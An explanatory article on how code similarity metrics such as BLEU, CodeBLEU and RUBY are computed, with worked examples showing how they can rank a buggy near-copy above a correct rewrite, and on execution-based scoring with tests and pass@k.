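# Code similarity metrics such as CodeBLEU and RUBY compared with running the code and with reference-free evaluation

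## The three ways to score generated code

A code evaluation metric is a procedure for scoring a program, typically one that a large language model (LLM) has written from a description in ordinary English. Researchers use these scores to rank models, track a model's progress during training and check whether a new method beats an old one. Nearly all scoring is automatic because human reviewers are slow and expensive, and a single study can produce tens of thousands of programs.

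Similarity metrics, such as BLEU, RUBY and CodeBLEU, measure how closely the generated program resembles a known good one. Execution-based evaluation runs the program, usually on tests. In reference-free evaluation, an LLM judges the code against the task, without a known good program or tests. Similarity metrics are the oldest of the three and take very little compute, but people dispute how well a high score indicates that a program works or is any good.

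### One task, three candidates

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns True if a string is a palindrome (it reads the same in both directions) and False otherwise. The task comes with a known good solution, the reference program. It compares each character in turn with the one at the mirrored position, returning False at the first mismatch and True if it reaches the end of the string.

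Three models each generate a candidate, the program to be scored. Candidate A is identical to the reference except that it tests for "equal" instead of "not equal", so it returns False at the first match. Candidate B has no loop; it reverses the string and compares the result with the original, which is correct. Candidate C returns the length of the string, which is wrong.

A similarity metric needs only a reference program to compare with the generated code. It returns a number, usually from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, without running either program. A scores highest. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, use nearly the same example. On their measure of surface resemblance, the buggy copy scores 0.99 against the reference, while the correct rewrite scores 0.48. C would score above zero because, like the reference, it defines a function,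 takes a string and returns a value.

Execution-based evaluation needs tests, which pair inputs with the outputs they should produce. It also needs a safe place to run unknown code, with the right compiler and libraries installed. Each test gives a pass or a fail. B passes and C fails. A fails on any palindrome, but it returns the right answer for "abc" because the middle letter equals itself and triggers the False, so it would pass a test suite that contained only "abc". Good tests also take work to write. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) from 263 functions in real projects and found that most had no directly reusable tests. Three researchers wrote and cross-checked the test programs, and each candidate runs in an isolated container.

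Reference-free evaluation needs only the task description and the candidate. An LLM judge, a model prompted or trained to score code, answers in the form its instructions request, such as a mark out of five, a yes or no, or a choice between two candidates. A careful judge would accept B, reject C and catch the swapped operator in A, but this isn't guaranteed. Code from real projects may also lack a description, as Dristi and Dwyer point out, leaving the judge nothing to check the code against.

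### What a similarity metric compares

The simplest metrics treat code as a sequence of tokens. A token is the smallest unit of code, such as a name, a keyword or a bracket. The line `return total + 1` has four tokens. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so the same line has three 2-grams: `return total`, `total +` and `+ 1`. BLEU counts how many of a candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference.

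Code has structure that a flat sequence doesn't show. A parser, the part of a compiler that works out grammar, turns a program into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts nest. For example, a return statement might contain an addition, which contains a name and a number. Data flow records which variable each value comes from, and can distinguish programs that tokens and trees cannot. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two functions for the mean of an array that differ only in whether the last line returns `x` or `y`. Their trees are identical and almost all their tokens match, but the returned value comes from a different variable in each.

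BLEU, RUBY and CodeBLEU are rule-based metrics that follow fixed formulas. Newer similarity metrics such as CodeBERTScore compare code using a trained neural network, but they still need a reference program.

### Correct code and useful code

Functional correctness is whether a program does what the task requires, whatever it looks like. Candidate B and the reference are functionally equivalent because they give the same outputs for the same valid inputs. People who work with generated code also want to be able to read and adapt it, and they may want it to be fast or secure. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, catalogues studies in which LLM judges rate code for readability, conciseness and helpfulness as well as correctness.

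Code that fails its tests can still be useful to a programmer. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) showed 49 professional programmers short Python tasks, each with a reference program and a model's attempt. The programmers judged whether the two were equivalent, how useful the attempt would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to fix. Only two of the 77 attempts that passed their tests were rated below "somewhat useful", the midpoint of the scale, but 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) also reached the midpoint. That share is probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately picked many tasks on which the test result and the similarity score disagreed, which added failing attempts that were similar to the reference, and because the models date from 2022 or earlier.

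Candidate A's similarity score of 0.99 is badly wrong as a measure of correctness, but about right as an estimate of the work needed to repair the function, provided the programmer spots the wrong operator. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) makes a similar argument with the task of removing empty entries from a dictionary. One failing snippet filters the dictionary by a slightly wrong condition, and another merely lists its values. Both score zero on the tests, although a developer would much rather have the first.

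So a metric can be a poor measure of correctness and still be somewhat useful for estimating effort. A study's reported "agreement with humans" therefore means little unless we know what the humans were asked.

### Snippets, systems and correlation

Researchers judge a metric by comparing its scores with something they trust more, either human ratings or test results. At the snippet level, they compare the scores program by program. At the system level, which many papers call the corpus level, they average each model's scores and compare the averages.

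A system-level average can hide important differences between models. Evtikhiev and Sokolov imagine two models that both average 50 on BLEU. Every program from the first scores 50 and is mediocre. Half the programs from the second score 100 and half score 0, so it solves half its tasks perfectly. Most developers would prefer the second model, even though both have the same system-level score. Snippet-level studies avoid this problem but need more ratings per snippet. Earlier work on machine translation recommends 15 ratings for a stable score. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had only about four per snippet, so they did no snippet-level analysis.

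The usual summary of such a comparison is a correlation coefficient, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores move together. Pearson's coefficient uses the values themselves and reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's uses only the ranks and reaches 1 whenever both sets put everything in the same order. Ren and colleagues published these system-level figures for four models that wrote Java from text descriptions:

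| Model | Average CodeBLEU (0 to 100) | Average human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.04 | 1.888 |
| 2 | 21.71 | 1.990 |
| 3 | 24.95 | 2.558 |
| 4 | 30.96 | 3.125 |

Both columns rise together, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is 0.977 because the points don't quite lie on a straight line. Both coefficients are calculated from only four points, so swapping the raters' marks for models 2 and 3 would lower Spearman's to 0.8 and Pearson's to 0.78. The table also doesn't show whether CodeBLEU can pick out the better of two individual programs. System-level agreement may be enough for a researcher ranking models, but a programmer deciding whether to trust a particular function needs snippet-level agreement.

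### From BLEU to LLM judges

Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 as an automatic score for machine translation between human languages. Software engineers later used translation models for code migration, which means moving a program from one programming language to another, and scored the results with BLEU. In *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019) objected that BLEU measures the accuracy of phrases, while migrated code should be judged by its behaviour. In one of their examples, a tool converting Java to C# split a single call in two and put half of it in the wrong place. The result does not compile, yet its BLEU score is 0.673 out of 1. They proposed RUBY, which compares two programs by their dependencies if possible, otherwise by their syntax trees, and by their tokens as a last resort.

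CodeBLEU followed in 2020, combining BLEU with extra weight for keywords, a comparison of syntax trees and a comparison of data flow. Ren and colleagues considered it too strict to count only exact matches with the reference, since this rejects correct programs that look different. They considered running the code impractical as a general method, because every language needs its own set-up, compilers and computing resources.

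Within a year the field had largely switched to running the code. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024), in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, trace the change to Kulal and colleagues, who in 2019 rejected BLEU as a measure of correctness and counted a task as solved if any of 100 generated programs passed all the tests. In 2021 OpenAI published HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with tests, along with its Codex model. HumanEval made pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k candidates passes every test, the usual way to report results. In Evtikhiev and Sokolov's list of 13 earlier works and models, eight of the nine from 2016 to 2020 reported BLEU, while three of the four from 2021 and 2022 ran the code.

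In 2022, Evtikhiev and Sokolov doubted that tests would replace similarity metrics soon. They argued that each new language or domain needs its own hand-made test set, and that weak models pass so few tests that the results may not reliably distinguish between them.

LLM judges were introduced in 2023. The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) describes an early one, ICE-Score, which has a model rate code for usefulness and for functional correctness.

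### Similarity metrics in current use

Dristi and Dwyer counted how often researchers still use similarity metrics. They searched for papers from 2021 to 2025 that mentioned CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU (a variant of BLEU that ignores very common n-grams), CodeBERTScore or CodeScore, then read the results and kept only papers that had used the metric in an evaluation. CodeBLEU was the most used, with 93 papers. That count is a minimum, since 2025 was not over when they made it. It doesn't show what share of the field uses CodeBLEU, because the search did not cover papers that used only tests. They also did not count uses of plain BLEU or RUBY.

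In papers from 2026, CodeBLEU is mostly no longer the main metric, but researchers still report it for several reasons. Surveys suggest a sharper decline. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as "increasingly marginalized", and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the de facto standard.

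Some papers use CodeBLEU when a benchmark has no tests. *CAT-RAG* (2026), on secure code generation, uses pass@k on a benchmark with tests and CodeBLEU, as a secondary measure, on one without. More often, CodeBLEU supplements a pass rate. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026) calls the shares of programs that compile and that pass all tests "correctness metrics" and CodeBLEU a "similarity metric". *PROBE* (2026) compares each candidate with every available reference program and keeps the best score, which reduces but does not remove the penalty for an unusual solution. *CodeForge-MA* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks CodeBLEU during training because a pass-or-fail score is hard to interpret while a model still fails nearly everything, but never uses CodeBLEU to choose between models.

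Code completion, where a model fills in the next lines of an existing project, is a special case. On one benchmark, *Green AI* (2026) scores completions by whether they match the real code exactly and by how many edits separate the two. The paper justifies this strictness by arguing that a completion should follow the project's naming conventions, so a correct line with the wrong names is worse than one with the right names.

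The choice of main score can change which model looks better. In one setting of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, their own small model and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex score almost the same on CodeBLEU (41.28 and 41.07). On the tests, with one attempt per task, the small model solves 22.81% of the tasks and GPT-5.2-Codex solves 32.55%.

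## How BLEU, CodeBLEU and RUBY are computed

Anyone can work out BLEU, CodeBLEU and RUBY scores by hand on a small program and see where every point comes from. Suppose the task is to return the largest item in a list. The reference program goes through the list and remembers the largest item so far:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
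    return best
```

It has 27 tokens if every name, keyword, number, operator, bracket and colon counts as one, and spaces and line breaks count as nothing. Candidate A is once more a near copy with a single wrong operator. It has `<` where the reference has `>`, so it returns the smallest item. Candidate B is once more a correct program written differently, and has 11 tokens:

```python
def largest(xs):
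    return max(xs)
```

### BLEU

BLEU starts from four precisions, one for each n-gram length from 1 to 4. A precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four (their product, then its fourth root) and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP, if the candidate is shorter than the reference:

```
p_n  = matched n-grams in the candidate / all n-grams in the candidate
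BP   = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 - r/c)
BLEU = BP * (p_1 * p_2 * p_3 * p_4)^(1/4)
```

Here c is the candidate's length in tokens and r is the reference's. Matches are "clipped", meaning each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, a candidate that only repeated the token `xs` would have a perfect 1-gram precision.

| | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
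|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (wrong) | 26/27 | 24/26 | 22/25 | 20/24 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Candidate B (right) | 8/11 | 5/10 | 4/9 | 3/8 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

A has one wrong token, so every n-gram containing it fails to match: one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. All the other n-grams match. The product of the four precisions is 0.652, and its fourth root is 0.90.

B's eight matching tokens are `def`, `largest`, `(`, `xs` (twice), `)`, `:` and `return`. The name `max` isn't in the reference, and clipping removes the second pair of parentheses because the reference has only one. Every match longer than one token is in the first line, `def largest(xs):`, so most of B's credit is for the function's header. CrystalBLEU is meant to reduce this kind of credit.

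The fourth root of B's product is 0.50, and the brevity penalty, e^(1 - 27/11), reduces that to 0.12. The penalty makes sense in translation, where a very short output has probably left something out, but BLEU also applies it to a program that does the same job in fewer tokens.

BLEU also does not account for where in the candidate an n-gram occurs. Tran and colleagues illustrate this with a reference "A B C D" and two translations, "A B E C D" and "C D E A B". Both contain the same matching pairs, "A B" and "C D", so they get the same score. If "A B" opens a file, "E" reads it and "C D" closes it, only the first translation works.

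Three other metrics from the processing of human language often appear beside BLEU in code papers:

- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of tokens that both programs contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and scores its length against the lengths of both programs.
- METEOR pairs up single tokens, gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra tokens, and subtracts points when the matches lie scattered in many short pieces.
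- ChrF compares runs of characters instead of runs of tokens, so `total_sum` gets partial credit against `total`.

They give B a higher score than BLEU does but still rank it below A. For ROUGE-L, A shares 26 tokens in order with the reference and B shares seven. With equal weight on covering the reference and on avoiding extra tokens, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.37.

### CodeBLEU's four parts

Ren and colleagues defined CodeBLEU as a weighted sum:

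```
CodeBLEU = α * BLEU
         + β * weighted n-gram match
         + γ * tree match
         + δ * data-flow match
```

The first part is ordinary BLEU. The weighted n-gram match uses only 1-grams and counts each keyword five times as much as any other token. It also applies the brevity penalty. Candidate A has five keywords (`def`, `for`, `in`, `if` and `return`) with a total weight of 25, and 22 other tokens with a total weight of 22. Only the `<` fails to match, so the score is 46/47, or 0.98.

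For the tree match, a parser called tree-sitter builds the syntax tree of each program. The metric lists all the subtrees of both and computes

```
tree match = matched subtrees of the candidate / subtrees of the reference
```

Ren and colleagues leave out the tree's leaves, which hold function and variable names, to compare only structure.

To compute the data-flow match, CodeBLEU extracts an item for each place a variable occurs, recording which variable its value comes from. It then renames the variables `var_0`, `var_1` and so on in order of appearance and drops their positions, so renaming a program's variables consistently does not lower the score. The score is the number of matching items divided by the number of items in the reference.

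The simplest weighting gives each of CodeBLEU's four parts 0.25. Ren and colleagues recommend 0.1 for each of the two n-gram parts and 0.4 for each of the two structural ones. They tried seven settings, each moving more weight to the structural parts, and the recommended one, which moved the most, agreed best with human ratings overall. For bug fixing alone, they found a better setting, with 0.4 on the weighted n-grams and 0.4 on data flow.

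The first worked example in the CodeBLEU paper is a short Java method with one parameter, `d`. The candidate converts the result to `float` instead of `int`, writes `c` instead of `d` in one place and `0.0` instead of `0`, and lacks a closing brace.

| Part | What matches | Score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | n-grams of 1 to 4 tokens | 75.43 |
| Weighted n-gram match | the wrong keyword `float` costs extra | 74.91 |
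| Tree match | 13 of 21 subtrees | 61.90 |
| Data-flow match | 2 of 3 items | 66.67 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | average of the four | 69.73 |

The reference has three data-flow items because `d` occurs three times. The first occurrence is the parameter, which has no source inside the method. The other two are uses in the body, which take their value from the parameter. The candidate has `c` in place of one of those two uses. The method doesn't declare `c`, so the parser's output yields no item for it.

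CodeBLEU is lower than BLEU here, as Ren and colleagues intended, and the recommended weights would lower it further, to 66.46. The candidate still gets about two thirds of the maximum score, even though it wouldn't compile.

In the CodeBLEU paper's second example, the candidate is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. The tree and data-flow parts both score 100, so the CodeBLEU score is 88.04, compared with 75.71 for BLEU. The example's caption gives different scores, 83.97 for CodeBLEU and 68.14 for BLEU. In both cases, CodeBLEU penalizes the harmless renaming less than BLEU does.

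### Bugs that the structural parts miss

Ren and colleagues support the use of data flow with two functions meant to compute the mean of an array, one of which returns the wrong variable. BLEU for the pair is 95.47 and the syntax-tree match is 100, so only the data-flow match drops much because of the bug. The final score may still drop only slightly. If the reference had ten data-flow items and the bug changed one of them, the data-flow match would be 0.9, and CodeBLEU would fall by 0.025 at equal weights or 0.04 at the recommended ones.

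Candidate A's bug doesn't register even there. The operators `<` and `>` are leaves, so the two trees are the same once the leaves are gone. A comparison doesn't pass a value from one variable to another, so the data flow is the same too. By the published formulas A scores:

```
equal weights:        0.25 * (0.90 + 0.98 + 1 + 1)                  = 0.97
recommended weights:  0.1 * 0.90 + 0.1 * 0.98 + 0.4 * 1 + 0.4 * 1   = 0.99
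```

A returns the wrong answer for any list containing two different numbers, yet it scores higher than the correct program in Ren and colleagues' second example. It also scores higher on CodeBLEU than on BLEU. The weights Ren and colleagues recommend make this worse, because 80% of the score comes from parts that do not distinguish `<` from `>`, `+` from `-`, or `xs[0]` from `xs[1]`.

CodeBLEU can also fail to detect a change in the order of operands. The documentation of codebleu, an unofficial Python package that computes the metric, compares a function that returns `a + b` with a reference that returns `second + first`. The tree and data-flow parts are both 1.0, which is fair because order doesn't matter in addition. If both plus signs were minus signs, all four parts would stay the same, but the two functions would return numbers of opposite sign.

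Candidate B does badly on every part. Its weighted n-gram match is 0.20 even though 16/19 of its weighted tokens match, because the brevity penalty applies again. Its tree shares almost nothing with the reference's except the parameter list. Variables appear twice in B and ten times in the reference, so its data-flow match can be at most 0.2. B's total is no more than about 0.15 at either set of weights, because CodeBLEU gives credit for the same structure under different names and B has a different structure.

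### What extra code costs

In CodeBLEU, BLEU and the weighted n-gram match divide by the number of n-grams in the candidate, so superfluous code lowers them. The tree and data-flow matches divide by the number of subtrees or data-flow items in the reference, so they measure how much of the reference the candidate covers. Extra subtrees or data-flow items in the candidate don't affect them.

Suppose a model writes the reference program exactly and then adds an unrelated function of the same length, also with five keywords but with different variable names. The copy already matches every n-gram in the reference, so the added function earns no credit. The precisions fall to 27/54, 26/53, 25/52 and 24/51, and BLEU is 0.49. The weighted match falls to 0.5, while the data-flow match stays at 1. The tree match loses only the subtree that contains the whole file, about one in fifteen. At the recommended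 weights, CodeBLEU is still about 0.87.

Extra code inside the function lowers the score somewhat more than extra code outside it, because every subtree that contains the new line changes, although the new line itself is not penalized. The structural parts don't count extra code as an error in itself, whether it is a superfluous helper function that may be harmless or a harmful line that resets `best` to zero just before the return.

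### RUBY's three levels

CodeBLEU always adds up all four parts. It can do so because tree-sitter returns some tree even for broken code, as with the missing brace in Ren and colleagues' example. RUBY instead picks one comparison out of three, depending on how much structure it is possible to recover from the candidate. Tran and colleagues define all three as one minus an edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one program into the other, divided by a measure of size:

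```
string similarity = 1 - token edits / length of the longer program
tree similarity   = 1 - tree edits  / (nodes in tree 1 + nodes in tree 2)
graph similarity  = 1 - graph edits / (size of graph 1 + size of graph 2)
```

The string similarity compares the programs as sequences of tokens. The tree similarity compares their syntax trees and allows edits that add, delete, replace or move a node. The graph similarity compares their program dependence graphs, in which vertices represent pieces of the program. An edge shows that one piece depends on another for its values or for whether it runs. The size of a graph is its number of vertices plus its number of edges.

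RUBY compares two programs by their graphs if it can build both graphs, by their trees if it can't but both programs parse, and by their strings otherwise. Tran and colleagues chose this order because graph scores agreed best with a human rater and string scores worst.

One example shows an advantage of comparing dependence graphs. The C# reference loops over a list with `foreach`, while the translation uses a counter, as in `for (int k = 0; k < part.Count; ++k)`, and gets each item by index. The rater gave the translation full marks, but its BLEU score was 0.4. The two methods have equivalent dependence graphs, so the different loop does not affect their graph similarity.

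The graph comparison helps less with candidate A. The wrong operator changes at most one label in the graph, so the score stays close to 1. B has no loop, no condition and no variable `best`, so most of the reference's graph has no match in B's graph. At the string level, A would score 0.96 (one edit in 27 tokens) and B 0.26 (20 edits).

Finding the exact edit distance between two graphs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Tran and colleagues approximate it with a method called Exas. A reimplementation of RUBY that uses a different approximation may give different scores, even with the same formula.

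### Whether RUBY's levels are comparable

The fallback rule matters only if the higher levels are often unavailable, as they were in 2019. Tran and colleagues took 375 methods translated from Java to C# by each of three systems and counted how many could be represented as a graph and how many as a tree. The systems were lpSMT, which translates phrase by phrase, like early systems for human languages; GNMT, Google's neural translation system of the time; and mppSMT, which follows the program's grammar as it translates.

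| System | Graph possible | Tree possible | Level RUBY uses: graph / tree / string |
|---|---|---|---|
| lpSMT | 75 (20%) | 123 (33%) | 75 / 48 / 252 |
| GNMT | 128 (34%) | 155 (41%) | 128 / 27 / 220 |
| mppSMT | 239 (64%) | 292 (78%) | 239 / 53 / 83 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, since a method with a graph also has a tree. Two thirds of the RUBY scores for lpSMT are string similarities, while nearly two thirds of those for mppSMT are graph similarities. The two systems' average RUBY scores are therefore averages of mostly different measurements.

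These measurements are on different scales. The string similarity divides the edit distance by the length of the longer program, while the tree and graph similarities divide it by the combined size of the two trees or graphs. For two programs of equal size, changing a tenth of the tokens lowers the string similarity by 0.1, but changing a tenth of the nodes lowers the tree similarity by 0.05. Two equally long token sequences with nothing in common score 0, whereas two trees of the same shape in which every label differs score 0.5, because replacing every node takes as many edits as half their combined size.

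RUBY's fallback to the string level can raise the score of a broken program. In the example that Tran and colleagues use against BLEU, lpSMT splits a constructor call in two and the result doesn't parse, so RUBY compares the code as strings. With every bracket and comma as a separate token, the reference has 18 tokens and the translation 19. Two edits turn the translation into the reference, one deleting a stray opening brace and the other replacing a semicolon with an opening brace. The string similarity is 1 - 2/19, or 0.89, which is high for code that doesn't compile. A correct method with a different structure could easily score lower on the graph level.

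Tran and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that translations with syntax errors may still make sense to a person but RUBY can judge them only by their tokens. Mixing levels did little harm to the ranking of systems in their data, since the average RUBY scores put the three systems in the same order as the average human scores. But this might be because a system that produces more parsable code is usually better anyway. The scores of two individual methods are harder to compare unless both come from the same level.

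Current models rarely write code that doesn't parse, so the string level would be used much less often today. In *PhySimCode*, Kundu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to watch a video of a physics simulation and write Python code that reproduces it. At least 94% of each model's programs compiled, which in Python is mainly a check of syntax. A tool can build a tree from any code that parses, but to build a dependence graph it must also work out which names refer to the same thing, and a fragment that calls code defined elsewhere may not contain that information.

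### Splitting code into tokens

So far every bracket has counted as its own token, but many implementations use a simpler rule. Microsoft's CodeBLEU script, *calc code bleu*, splits each program at spaces, and codebleu does the same unless the user supplies another tokenizer. Under that rule `def largest(xs):` is two tokens, `def` and `largest(xs):`, and the reference program has 18 tokens instead of 27.

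Candidate A then has precisions of 17/18, 15/17, 13/16 and 11/15, and its BLEU drops from 0.90 to 0.84. Candidate B matches three of its four tokens but has no matching 3-gram or 4-gram. Its BLEU is zero because BLEU multiplies the four precisions.

Spacing also starts to matter. In Tran and colleagues' C# example, the translation has `IsSimilar(`, which is one token, and the reference has `IsSimilar (`, which is two, so a space that has no effect on the program lowers the score. In the weighted n-gram match, the `if` in `if(x` isn't recognized as a keyword and loses its extra weight. The Microsoft script also reads one program per line of its input file. That is harmless for Java, but Python depends on line breaks and indentation, so a Python function can't go in as written.

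The same problem occurs in translation between human languages. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) scored one system's output against the same reference translation under several tokenizations and got different scores. It concluded that BLEU scores are comparable only when the reference is processed the same way, and that leaving this step to each user leads to errors.

### Zeros, lengths and averages

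Many implementations avoid a zero like B's by smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small number. The codebleu package reports a BLEU part of 0.1042 for its example of the two addition functions, although they share no 4-gram. The formula gives this value when the 4-gram match count is set to 0.1 instead of 0. The same replacement raises B's score under space-splitting from 0 to 0.006.

Descriptions of the brevity penalty differ too. Ren and colleagues use the exponential form, e^(1 - r/c). Tran and colleagues describe the penalty as the ratio of the two lengths, c/r. For candidate B, the exponential form gives a penalty of 0.23 and a BLEU of 0.12, while the ratio gives a penalty of 11/27, or 0.41, and a BLEU of 0.20.

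| How BLEU is calculated | Candidate A (wrong) | Candidate B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Every bracket a token, exponential penalty | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Every bracket a token, length-ratio penalty | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Split at spaces, no smoothing | 0.84 | 0 |
| Split at spaces, 0.1 in place of a zero | 0.84 | 0.006 |

None of these choices makes B score higher than A, but they change the scores by as much as 0.2. Researchers often claim an improvement based on a much smaller difference.

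BLEU for a whole test set can be calculated in two ways. One is to calculate BLEU for each program and average the scores. The other is to add up the matches and the totals over all programs and apply the formula once. The two methods give similar scores for A and B together, 0.51 and 0.52, but the second hides programs that would score zero on their own.

*Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) studied models that write English comments for code. It found that published results on different datasets were hard to compare because they used BLEU variants that differed in smoothing, tokenizer and method of aggregating across programs.

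### Versions of the software

Even the same BLEU variant can give different scores under different versions of a library. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) scored one set of generated summaries with BLEU variants built on NLTK, a Python library for processing language. Two of the variants gave very different scores under different NLTK releases between 3.2 and 3.5 because one smoothing method was implemented incorrectly. Release 3.6 fixed the error. The paper calls it unacceptable to compare BLEU scores across papers without checking that the variant is the same.

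CodeBLEU has had a larger change of this kind. Version 0.8.0 of codebleu, from November 2026, scores the two addition functions at 0.7135, while earlier releases scored them at 0.5537. The whole difference comes from the weighted n-gram match, which rose from 0.1109 to 0.75. The new value follows the published formula, which divides the weight of the matching tokens (15) by the total weight of the candidate's tokens (20). Multiplying the weighted 1-gram score by the ordinary 2-gram, 3-gram and 4-gram scores and taking the fourth root, as in BLEU, gives the old value.

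Older results, possibly including some of the original ones, may therefore rest on a different formula from the one in the paper. Single tokens are easier to match than runs of four, so under the published formula the weighted part should normally be well above BLEU. In both of Ren and colleagues' worked examples, however, it is within a point of BLEU, which suggests that they too used longer n-grams. With longer n-grams, Candidate A would get 0.95 instead of 0.97.

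CodeBLEU scores also depend on the parser. The codebleu documentation warns that updates to tree-sitter's grammars can change the shape of the trees and therefore the scores, and it advises users to record the package, parser and grammar versions with their results. It also describes the package's data-flow extraction as approximate, because the extraction doesn't apply all the rules a compiler would.

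Some programs have no data flow, such as a script that only prints fixed messages, and the data-flow formula then divides zero by zero. One published implementation prints a warning and returns a data-flow score of 0 if it finds no data flow anywhere in the reference programs, so such a script compared with an identical copy would get a CodeBLEU score of 0.75 with equal weights and 0.6 with the recommended ones.

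Both the Microsoft script and codebleu use equal weights by default, rather than the weights Ren and colleagues recommend. On the addition example, the recommended weights would give 0.89 instead of 0.71. A paper that reports CodeBLEU without stating its weights has probably used the defaults.

### The choice of reference

The choice of reference program has the largest effect on the score. BLEU allows several references and counts matches for each n-gram up to its highest count in any one of them. Adding `return max(xs)` as a second reference for the list task raises B's score from 0.12 to 1 and leaves A's at 0.90. B, the correct program, now scores higher than A, but only because someone thought of its solution beforehand.

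*VISION* (2024), which describes an AI assistant for operating scientific instruments, gives a practical example. Two models wrote equivalent loops to turn a sample through a range of angles and take a measurement at each. There were two equally good references, one with `sam.measure(exposure_time=0.5)` and the other with `sam.measure(0.5)`.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder | Mistral-NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU against the reference with `exposure_time=0.5` | 0.782 | 0.530 |
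| CodeBLEU against the reference with `0.5` | 0.433 | 0.824 |

All four programs do the same job, but which model scores clearly higher depends on the reference. The tree and data-flow parts are the same for both models in each row, so the difference comes only from the n-gram parts. The recommended weights would narrow the gaps, to 0.91 against 0.81 and 0.65 against 0.81, but the higher-scoring model would still depend on the reference.

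Who wrote the reference code can matter as much as what it contains. For PhySimCode, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the first version of the references, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the ten models tested. Kundu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 strip the comments from the references so that a Claude model wouldn't gain from sharing their style. The ten models' CodeBLEU scores ranged from 0.187 to 0.241, with GPT-5 mini first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second. Kundu and colleagues call the metric "partially unreliable" for their task because many different programs can simulate the same physics.

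## How running the code becomes a score

A test checks what a program does and ignores its wording. Whether the code has `exposure_time=0.5` or just `0.5`, a choice that changed the CodeBLEU ranking in the VISION example, makes no difference to a test. The result depends on the choice of tests instead. For the task of returning the largest item in a list, a test can be one line:

```python
assert largest([1, 3, 2]) == 3
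```

Candidate A, the near copy with the wrong operator, returns 1 and fails. Candidate B, which calls `max`, returns 3 and passes. This one test reverses the BLEU ranking, where A scored 0.90 and B scored 0.12. Testing on a list of equal items would not reverse it, because the smallest item is also the largest, so both candidates pass. The table adds a third program, which wrongly returns the first item of the list.

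| Test input | Right answer | Candidate A (wrong) | Candidate B (right) | First item (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 3, 2]` | 3 | 1, fail | 3, pass | 1, fail |
| `[3, 1, 2]` | 3 | 1, fail | 3, pass | 3, pass |
| `[5, 5, 5]` | 5 | 5, pass | 5, pass | 5, pass |
| `[7]` | 7 | 7, pass | 7, pass | 7, pass |

Only the first test catches both wrong programs. The tests in real benchmarks also miss wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found that pass rates on HumanEval fell when its tasks had more tests.

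### From samples to passes

The usual procedure comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval. Chen and colleagues gave the model a function's header and a description of what the function should do, and the model wrote the body. They cut the output off as soon as the model started something new, such as another function. They drew 200 samples for each of the 164 tasks, with some randomness so that the samples would differ, which made 32,800 programs to run against an average of 7.7 tests each.

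Each program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it from altering the machine, reading sensitive data or sending data out. This protection is needed because generated code is often wrong in unpredictable ways, and models learn from public code that is sometimes malicious. Chen and colleagues thought an ordinary container was not enough because it can share resources with the host machine. They used gVisor, which emulates those resources, and firewall rules that blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

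A time limit stops infinite loops, but it also fails correct programs that run slowly. Chen and colleagues set a three-second limit when they tested their Codex model on APPS, a set of 10,000 coding problems. With 1,000 samples per task, Codex solved 3.23% of the hardest problems. Counting programs that timed out on some tests but failed no others raises the figure to 5.85%.

A program passes only if it passes every test for its task. The last step turns the passes and failures for each task into an estimate and averages the estimates over all tasks.

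### pass@k

Suppose a researcher draws n samples for a task and c of them pass. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes, as

```
pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all failures. With 10 samples and 3 passes:

```
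k = 1:  1 - C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 - 7/10   = 0.30
k = 5:  1 - C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 - 21/252 = 0.917
```

At k = 1 the formula gives the share of samples that pass. For k = 8 and above it gives 1, because only seven samples fail, so any eight must include one that passes.

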